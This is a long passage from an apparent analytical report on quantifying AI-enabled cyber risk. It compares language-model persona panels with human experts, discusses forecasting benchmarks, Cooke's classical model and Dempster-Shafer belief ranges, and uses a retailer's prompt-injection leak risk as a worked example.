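With the same procedure, Opus 4.1's estimates imply 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. Their written reasons don't explain the gap, because both models cited the same limits on growth, such as police action and a saturated market, but put very different numbers on them. SaferAI's model gave lower quantities than the human experts, but Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones, so an analyst can't correct for the use of language models by adding a fixed percentage.

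Another disagreement came from the wording of the question about ransoms, which could refer to the average per paying victim ($550,000) or per successful attack ($165,000). For the least capable AI, the human experts' median first estimate was $550,000, while four of the five personas in each model's panel started near $165,000.

Lorenz and Fritz treat $550,000 as the intended reading, but SaferAI's baseline is $165,000, exactly 70% lower. If SaferAI used the experts' answers unchanged, damage per successful attack would rise from $815,000 to $1.2 million before AI had any effect. SaferAI's largest gap between the experts and the language model may therefore come partly from two readings of the same question. If so, the experts gave the answer that didn't fit the risk model.

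Opus 4.1's results got worse in the second round. Its only persona that had started from $550,000 was told that it was an outlier and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, a figure that fits neither reading.

### Why five personas are not five experts

Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, because some of the errors cancel out. Personas of one model share the same training and are likely to share its mistakes. If k estimates are equally uncertain and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

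k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation is 0.2 among human experts and 0.9 among personas, five experts are worth 2.8 independent estimates and five personas are worth 1.09. A thousand personas would be worth only 1.11, and their close agreement would come mostly from repeating one opinion.

These correlations are invented, but the malware questions suggest that personas matter less than the choice of model. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, the average estimate moved by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. The two models differed by at least 7.8 points. An analyst who wants real disagreement should therefore use models from different developers, though even those may share errors because they learn from much of the same text.

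### How well models forecast real events

Forecasting contests avoid the problem of unknown answers because the events either happen or don't. They usually use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In October 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the same benchmark, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

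The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that the forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model was shown. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no human or AI forecaster on the benchmark had reliably beaten the market price it received. Copying a good published estimate can therefore look like forecasting skill, as recall can.

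On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people. In a contest in early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of leading AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hid from the AI systems. On 99 shared questions, the AI team scored 1.25 points lower, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI systems later took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

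Tests on past events are less reliable because the model's training data may include the outcome. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research showing that models told to ignore later information don't behave as if they lacked it. Asking a model to "predict" the cost of NotPetya from the facts available in 2016 would therefore mostly test recall.

### What carries over to rare attacks

Finding and using base rates is the skill most likely to carry over. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. An analyst could have a model search court records, insurance studies and police reports for the number of ransomware groups. Models should also be good at questions such as whether ransom payments will exceed $1 billion next year.

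SaferAI's questions differ because they are conditional on criminals having an AI of a given ability. The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts quoted there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

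The questions also concern AI, a subject on which both human and AI forecasters have done badly. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. Telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't help much because, according to the same experts, the model then raises every AI-related estimate without working out the consequences.

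Forecasting contests offer little evidence about how well language models estimate quantities, which is where SaferAI found the largest gaps. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes. In the Metaculus contest, the AI team did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers, but there were only 21 such questions.

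Contests are also a poor test of forecasts of rare events, because large relative errors in small probabilities barely affect the score. If an attack has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster says 1%, the expected Brier score worsens by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. That is a thousandth of the superforecasters' score of 0.081, but an insurer who relied on the forecast would overestimate the expected loss tenfold.

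### The case for using models anyway

Defenders of language-model panels point first to cost and speed. Lorenz and Fritz ran the ransomware panel in 11 minutes with each of two models, for $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. Murray and colleagues argue that at such prices a model only has to match human forecasters to be useful. For SaferAI's other eight scenarios, the realistic alternative was no panel. The tested models also date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

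The other advantage is that an analyst can repeat the exercise whenever the evidence changes, or remove one fact to see how much the answer depends on it. For example, Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ambiguous ransom question to ask clearly about victims who pay, then ran both panels again. All ten personas then gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000. Recalling nine experts to check the wording would have taken far longer.

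Because repeated runs are cheap, an analyst can also try several models and wordings and report only the most convenient result. Analysts can guard against this by choosing the models and wording in advance and publishing every run. Repetition doesn't remove a bias that every run shares, so human experts are still worth paying for the estimates that matter most. Lorenz and Fritz suggest having people estimate the core quantities and models fill in the rest. In the ransomware model, people should first estimate the number of groups and the attempts per group, where the choice of language model alone changed the total nineteenfold.

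## Testing experts on questions with known answers

SaferAI gave the nine human experts in its ransomware study equal weight without first testing them. An organiser can test experts by adding questions whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. The best-known way to use the results is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. It gives experts who do well on the test questions more weight on the study's main questions.

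### How the classical model scores calibration

For each test question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have on average 0.5 true answers in the lowest bin, 4.5 in each of the middle two and 0.5 in the highest.

Suppose a confident expert's bins hold 2, 3, 3 and 2 answers. The expert's 90% ranges contained only six answers out of ten. The model measures the mismatch as

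T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers in a bin and p is the share expected there. In this case

T = 20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 4) ≈ 6.2

The calibration score is the p-value of this result, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. A T of 6.2 gives a score of about 0.10. With twenty questions and the same share of answers in each bin, T doubles to 12.4 and the score drops to about 0.006.

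A ten-question test can pass a badly overconfident expert, because statisticians usually reject a hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is also only approximate with so few questions. Counting misses is more revealing, because a calibrated expert would have four or more of the ten answers fall outside their 90% ranges only 1.3% of the time.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert's score depends on luck, and is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts take separate tests, there is about a one-in-three chance that one scores more than three times as high as the other.

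### From scores to weights

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. The organiser finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. For each question, an expert's informativeness is

I = Σ p ln(p/r)

where r is the share of that interval that a bin covers. The narrower an expert's middle bins, the higher the score.

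Suppose the panel's values for one question run from 10 to 110, which gives an interval from 0 to 120. The table compares the confident expert with a cautious one whose ranges are three times as wide, assuming that their ranges on the other questions are similar and that nobody else on the panel gets any weight.

| | Confident expert | Cautious expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 40, 50, 60 | 20, 50, 80 |
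| Answers in the four bins | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| Calibration score | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Informativeness | 1.31 | 0.37 |
| Calibration × informativeness | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Weight after 10 questions | 39% | 61% |
| Weight after 20 questions with the same shares | 8% | 92% |

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their two scores, and experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

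The organiser then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the endpoints of their ranges instead would be a mistake. If two equally weighted experts give 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely.

### Whether performance weights work

Test results suggest that experts often misjudge their own uncertainty, even about subjects they know well. The largest collection of results, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. In an earlier count of 33 studies, *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate.

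Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies when researchers scored both on the questions used to set the weights. This comparison favours performance weights because the organiser has already seen which experts did well on those questions.

Cooke and colleagues therefore also ran an out-of-sample test. They set the weights using 80% of a study's questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten questions). Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies.

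The improvement came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Narrower ranges may suit a company planning for a typical year, but a company deciding how much to hold in reserve against a disaster may prefer the wider ones.

Cooke and colleagues also checked how close the forecasts came to the true values. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from a version of performance weighting that sets weights separately for each question. Compared with averaging medians, this weighting reduced error by 39%, not the 65% the researchers report. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights reduced it by 32%. A security team with no time to write test questions can therefore get most of the benefit by asking experts for ranges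 and pooling the resulting distributions with equal weights.

### Objections to the evidence

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both evaluations, so it matters how well they address criticism. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier comparisons judged the methods with the same formula and the same questions used to set the performance weights. The out-of-sample test uses new questions but keeps the formula. The comparison with true values is a better answer because it measures how close the medians are to the truth, which the formula doesn't reward.

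Cooke and colleagues tested another objection, that differences between experts may be noise caused by things like tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in about two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

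The shuffling test is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at these questions. It doesn't refute the case for equal weights, contrary to what Cooke and colleagues argue, because ten questions may be too few to identify the better experts. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts' weights varied between 0 and 100% depending on which 13 questions were used to set them. The researchers accept that their out-of-sample test supports the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

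Test questions can also be too alike. The p-value assumes that they are independent, but a single surprise can affect many answers at once. If a new AI tool doubled the number of software flaws that researchers find, one failure to foresee it could make an expert wrong on ten questions about flaw counts. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimates that 18 to 21 questions in three social-science studies held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

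A simple correction multiplies T by the effective number of questions divided by the actual number. If the confident expert's twenty questions were equivalent to only twelve independent ones, T would fall from 12.4 to 7.5 and the score would rise from 0.006 to 0.058, just enough to pass. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value. Calleo shows that if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

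### Uses in cybersecurity

*Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues, 2019) uses structured expert judgement to estimate the risk of attacks that reach a company through its suppliers. Security specialists provide the numbers missing from attack records.

The specialists first estimate the chance of a harmful attack when monitoring has found no infected devices, then the chance when it has found one. Suppose they answer 2% and 5%. The researchers' illustrative model, a logistic regression, adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each infected device, so these answers imply a 12% chance with two. To check the answers, the analyst also asks about two devices. If the specialist says 30%, the answers are inconsistent and the specialist has to revise some of them. Redondo and colleagues' numerical example shows that a company could use the method, but not that the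 method's forecasts are accurate.

Other security models weight experts without testing them. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) combines experts' estimates of how well security controls work and gives more weight to experts who rate their own expertise highly. This is quick, but it could favour overconfident experts. The paper partly guards against this by calculating the mean and median with and without the self-ratings, then using the lowest of the four results.

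### The Brier score and rare events

The classical model scores estimates of quantities. For yes-or-no events, forecasters usually use the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so the score is their average, about 0.047. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

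Analysts get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an analyst thinks an event has a 30% chance, their expected score is 0.21 if they report 30% and 0.25 if they report 10%, and lower scores are better. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Critics of the classical model point out that its calibration score is not proper, so an expert might score better by reporting something other than what they believe.

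For one-in-a-thousand events, a tenfold error barely changes the Brier score, and luck can also put the worse forecaster ahead. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated attacks a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and the first is right. There is a 90% chance that no attack happens, in which case the first forecaster scores better by about 0.0001. If any attack happens, the second forecaster scores better despite overstating the risk tenfold. If the true chance were 1%, the first forecaster would still score better 37% of the time. A different scoring rule wouldn't solve this, because there are too few events to learn from.

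### Calibration training

Organisers can also train experts instead of only weighting their answers. In calibration training, people answer questions with ranges or probabilities, see the correct answers, and adjust how confident they are. *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, by Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, treats the benefit as settled. It says that to deny that subjective probabilities can be measured and improved is "a rejection of scientifically validated facts".

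People can probably learn to stop giving ranges that are too narrow, and this improvement could carry over to security questions. But better quiz results wouldn't show that someone can estimate attacks well. A trained analyst who knows nothing about ransomware should give very wide ranges, which would be calibrated but not very useful. Someone asked for 90% ranges could even appear calibrated without trying, by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one.

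It is also unclear how long the effect of training lasts. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) says that training can remove bias, but that nobody knows when experts need retraining. A large company could study both questions by training a randomly chosen half of its security analysts and comparing the two halves' security forecasts after one month and after a year.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

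The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and members of the public to forecast AI's development and effects. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

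| Reported losses | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Past growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $86 billion |

The last column simply extrapolates the growth in reported losses, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The experts' forecast for 2031 is below that trend even in their rapid scenario. Three years of growth is a weak basis for a six-year forecast, but the experts would need a good reason to expect a slowdown while AI was advancing rapidly.

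These forecasts cover far more than AI-enabled crime. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), losses linked to AI were $893 million in 2025, about 4% of the total, although the real figure is probably much higher. Reported losses also miss most cybercrime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts worldwide damage from cybercrime at around $500 billion a year.

Scoring the forecasts will take years. The FBI published its 2025 total in April 2026, so the 2026 total should appear in spring 2027. But the scenarios depend on what AI can do in 2030, so nobody will know until then whether to compare the 2026 total with $25 billion or $31 billion.

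Participants in the ninth wave also estimated the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance by then. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The estimate therefore includes both accidents and attacks, so an insurer that covers only attacks could not use it directly.

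### How earlier forecasts turned out

LEAP has little track record so far, but some early results suggest that its panel underestimated AI. In the eighth wave, in spring 2026, respondents forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

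Another question shows how much wording matters. Experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2030. OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026, as Scientific American reported. But the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. That forecast will probably get an excellent score even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

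In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters giving the actual outcomes on four benchmarks an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

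Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicted that rare attacks wouldn't happen would score well on such a test until one did.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared 421 people's forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The median forecast was close on most of them but too low on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where it was 62% and AI reached 82%. Some forecasters had expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores. GovAI's respondents also expected dangerous hacking abilities to arrive later than now seems likely, so analysts should be wary of any expert estimate that depends on slow progress in AI hacking.

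### Test questions for a security team

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions about the future over questions about the past, and questions from the experts' own field over loosely related ones. Future questions have the added benefit that nobody can remember the answer. The retailer's security team could use these:

| Question | When the answer arrives | What it leaves out |
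|---|---|---|
| How many flaws will the public vulnerability register add next quarter? | In three months | Whether attackers use them |
| How many flaws will the US government add next quarter to its catalogue of exploited flaws? | In three months | Weaknesses in the retailer's own assistant |
| How many AI-related complaints will the FBI count this year, after 22,364 in 2025? | Next spring | Victims who don't notice that AI was involved |
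| How many of the next 200 test injections will get past the assistant's filter? | Within weeks | How many criminals will try |

Five such questions each quarter would give twenty in a year. They should cover different subjects, so that a single surprising event doesn't affect most of the results. The team should also record what the simple rules would have predicted, because an expert whose forecasts are no more accurate than repeating last quarter's figure has shown little skill.

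Skill at these questions may not carry over to rare attacks. Flaw counts have a long quarterly history, so an expert can predict them well by following the trend, but there is no such trend for the chance that a criminal group starts targeting shopping assistants. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it couldn't be used to decide whose views to trust. The test injections are closest to what the retailer needs, but they measure only the share of attempts that succeed, not the number of attempts, which depends on what criminals want and what else they could attack.

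The test also covers estimates only up to the 95% value, and the most expensive losses lie above it. For a calibrated expert, about one answer in twenty should fall above that value. Twenty questions can therefore give the retailer some idea of whether the expert's ranges are too narrow, but almost no idea of whether a loss the expert calls one in a thousand is really one in a hundred.

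## Giving a range of belief instead of one probability

Testing can show whether an expert's probabilities are accurate, but a probability doesn't show how much evidence the expert had. An expert could estimate a 20% chance of an attack from years of records or by guessing. One proposed remedy is to ask experts for a range of probabilities, which should be wider when they have less evidence.

### The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

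In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study. The rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. An Australian bank paid for the work. According to the team's page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the results.

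For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Assuming no new safety measures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm.

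Attacks carried out with AI fall under "weapons and cyberattacks", a category with an estimated 21% chance of catastrophic harm, or 12% if governments and companies take cost-effective measures. Attacks on AI systems have their own category, which was not among the five most severe. Its estimated chance of catastrophic harm was between 5% and 10% with the same measures.

If the risk is constant, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year. An insurer still couldn't use that figure for cyberattacks, because the category also includes biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons. The study also has no baseline for what the risk would be without AI. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk.

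Experts also seem to have read the question differently. One wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceed a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. The survey's scale has no such level, but $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion over five years, so this expert was probably counting total damage. Counted that way, catastrophe could be close to certain. If AI's share of cybercrime damage worldwide matched the 4% in the FBI's figures, GovAI's estimate of worldwide damage would put the AI share at $100 billion or more over five years. An expert who imagined a single disaster would give a much lower probability, and the average combines both kinds of answer.

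Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the probabilities for separate risks. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

### A hundred points, however little an expert knows

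In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 84 of the 272 experts rated weapons and cyberattacks. But each expert's probabilities for a risk had to add up to 100%. An expert with evidence for assigning only 60 percentage points still had to assign the other 40.

An expert who knows nothing might give each of the five severity levels 20 points, which would put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, almost the same as the panel's 21%. The panel didn't spread its points evenly, since its average severity was 3.49 and an even spread would give 3. But readers can't tell from the 21% how much of it came from evidence. The probability from an even spread also depends on how many levels the form has. With ten levels, the top level would get 10%.

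The study's 95% interval for the 21%, from 15.1% to 27.5%, doesn't solve this, because it shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. If all 84 had spread their points evenly because they knew nothing, the interval would have shrunk to exactly 20% and looked perfectly precise.

Spreading points across severity levels is still better than choosing one level, as Saeri and colleagues argue, because it lets experts show that they are unsure how bad the harm will be. But they still can't use it to indicate how little evidence they have for their answer.

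### Belief and plausibility

To record a range of belief, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but add two questions: how strong is the evidence that the event will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them is the remaining weight, which counts neither for nor against the claim.

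In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might all have stars. If asked for a single probability, the person might say 1/3, the share of seen faces that have a star.

These ideas come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Intensional Cyberforensics* (2013) quotes Shafer's example of a witness who has a 0.9 chance of being reliable. What she reports is true if she is reliable, but it may still be true if she isn't. Her report therefore justifies a 0.9 degree of belief in the claim and zero belief in its negation, leaving the other 0.1 uncommitted.

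Suppose the retailer's analyst is considering whether a prompt injection will make the customer-service assistant leak personal records this year. The analyst assigns a weight of 0.1 to a leak, based on leaks at similar companies, and 0.5 to no leak, based on the assistant's good test results. The analyst leaves the remaining 0.4 uncommitted because nobody knows whether criminals will try anything the tests didn't cover.

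Belief = 0.1

Plausibility = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The analyst reports a range from 0.1 to 0.5. Turning it into one probability requires a further assumption. Lohn's formula divides the weight for the claim by the total committed weight, which gives 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%. Splitting the uncommitted 0.4 evenly between the claim and its negation gives 30%.

Recording the weights separately could also clarify disagreements. In a study Lohn discusses, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Under his formula, both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The weight against catastrophe would then be 0.0015 for the worried group and 0.4995 for the sceptics, so they would disagree only about the reasons to expect safety. Lohn acknowledges that nobody asked the groups for these weights, and their stated arguments suggest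 that their beliefs differed too.

His proposal is mainly about catastrophes with no precedent. He considers ordinary cyber intrusions common enough to estimate from statistics. This suggests that analysts need ranges more for new attacks on AI agents than for AI-written phishing.

### How new evidence changes the range

Suppose the assistant's supplier now reports that an update makes such leaks impossible, and the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the report is right. The analyst then assigns 0.5 of their belief to there being no leak and leaves the other 0.5 uncommitted.

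Dempster's rule is the standard way to combine two independent sources. The analyst multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other. A product counts for the claim if both weights support it, or if one supports it and the other is uncommitted. Products count against the claim in the same way.

For: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

Against: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70

Uncommitted: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

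Conflict: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other three weights by 0.95 so that they add up to 1. The table also shows the result if, instead of the supplier's report, an informant with a 50% chance of being reliable warned that a criminal group was about to cause such a leak.

| | For | Against | Uncommitted | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
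| After the supplier's report | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| After the informant's warning | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 to 0.67 |

Either piece of evidence narrows the range and moves it. Yager's rule, which Lohn also describes, can widen the range because it adds the conflict to the uncommitted weight instead of discarding it. The informant's warning conflicts with the earlier tests, so under Yager's rule the range would widen to between 0.30 and 0.75. That is a reasonable response to contradictory evidence, but two analysts with the same facts can report different ranges if they use different rules.

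Dempster's rule also produces false precision when sources aren't independent. If five experts read the same test results and each reported the original 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the rule would combine them into a range from 0.03 to 0.05, although the group knows no more than any one of them. Five personas of one language model would cause the same problem. For experts who have seen the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. In his example, two experts each leave 0.7 uncommitted. Pooling leaves that amount unchanged, while Dempster's rule cuts it to about 0.5.

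### When sources contradict each other

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by itself, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

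Defenders reply that the inputs are at fault, because each doctor left no weight uncommitted and so completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis. If the analyst assumes each doctor has only a 90% chance of being reliable, a tenth of each doctor's weight becomes uncommitted. The same rule then gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour 1%.

This reply is convincing for the medical case, but the result then depends on a reliability figure the analyst has to choose. Lohn's example shows how much such choices matter. Two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of their weight is uncommitted, the combined range is 0.32 to 1. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 0.042 and Yager's gives 0.03 to 0.32. Lohn calls the variety of methods and results an important shortcoming. Asking experts how much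 weight they put against the claim would remove part of the problem, since the analyst would no longer have to guess how much of the rest is uncommitted.

### Whether a probability distribution would do as well

Critics can also argue that ordinary probability can already express ignorance. An analyst who knows little about leaks can put a wide distribution over their yearly frequency, perhaps with a 90% interval from 0.01 to 2, while one with a thousand company-years of records can use a narrow one. Both distributions might have the same mean, but their widths would show who knew more. A distribution also fits directly into a Monte Carlo simulation.

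Lohn accepts that distributions improve on single probabilities, but objects that the analyst has to choose a shape, such as a bell curve, which adds structure that the evidence rarely justifies. The choice of shape can matter a great deal, as it does for the most expensive losses. But the weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 are also judgements, and the analyst would find it hard to explain why the last is 0.4 rather than 0.3.

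Distributions are easier to test than ranges. If 100 similar retailers each had a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for a leak, anything from 10 to 50 leaks would fit, and someone who always answered "0 to 1" could never be wrong. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He argues that their main purpose is to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk.

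Researchers also disagree about what the range means. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* explains that belief and plausibility can serve as lower and upper limits on a probability, but that Shafer regards them as a way of representing evidence. Klopotek (2017), in *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function*, quotes the theorist Philippe Smets's warning that Dempster-Shafer theory is "not a model for poorly known probabilities". Lohn says the two numbers are sometimes limits on a probability, but may no longer be when sources conflict. An insurer needs to know which meaning applies, because only limits on a probability can be multiplied by a loss.

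### One spending decision

Suppose the retailer's range does give limits on a probability. The retailer could prevent the leak by having an employee approve every message that contains personal data. If the mean loss from a leak is $580,000, the earlier illustrative figure, and there is at most one leak a year, approval would save an average of $58,000 a year at the bottom of the range and $290,000 at the top.

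| Yearly cost of approval | At a probability of 0.1 | At a probability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Buy | Buy |
| $160,000 | Don't buy | Buy |
| $400,000 | Don't buy | Don't buy |

If approval costs either $30,000 or $400,000, the choice at that price is the same for every probability in the range. At $160,000, approval is worth buying only if the chance of a leak is above 28%. An analyst using the 17% from Lohn's formula would not buy it, while one using the 30% from an even split would, so the decision would depend on how the analyst assigned probability where evidence was lacking.

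In this case, the retailer needs a further rule to decide from a range. A cautious retailer could use the top of the range and buy. Applying that rule to every threat would be very expensive, because a threat with no evidence for or against it has a plausibility of 1. A retailer that used the bottom of the range would ignore any threat that hasn't yet left evidence.

Supporters of single probabilities add that the retailer can't avoid having one, because if it declines to pay $160,000, it is acting as if the chance were below 28%, whatever it writes in the risk register. This argument strongly supports the claim that every decision needs a cut-off, but it doesn't show that the retailer should report its cut-off as an estimate. An insurer reading "below 28%" would take it as evidence about leaks, but the figure comes from the price of the approval step.

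The retailer could also find out more before it decides. If it received the supplier's report, the most that approval could save would fall to about $153,000, and the retailer shouldn't buy it. If it received the informant's warning instead, the least that approval could save would rise to $232,000, and the retailer should buy it. An analyst who started from 30% could also discover this by checking how the choice changes between 10% and 50%, but would have no reason to try those values based on the 30% alone.

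## Recording and revising one company's estimate for prompt injection

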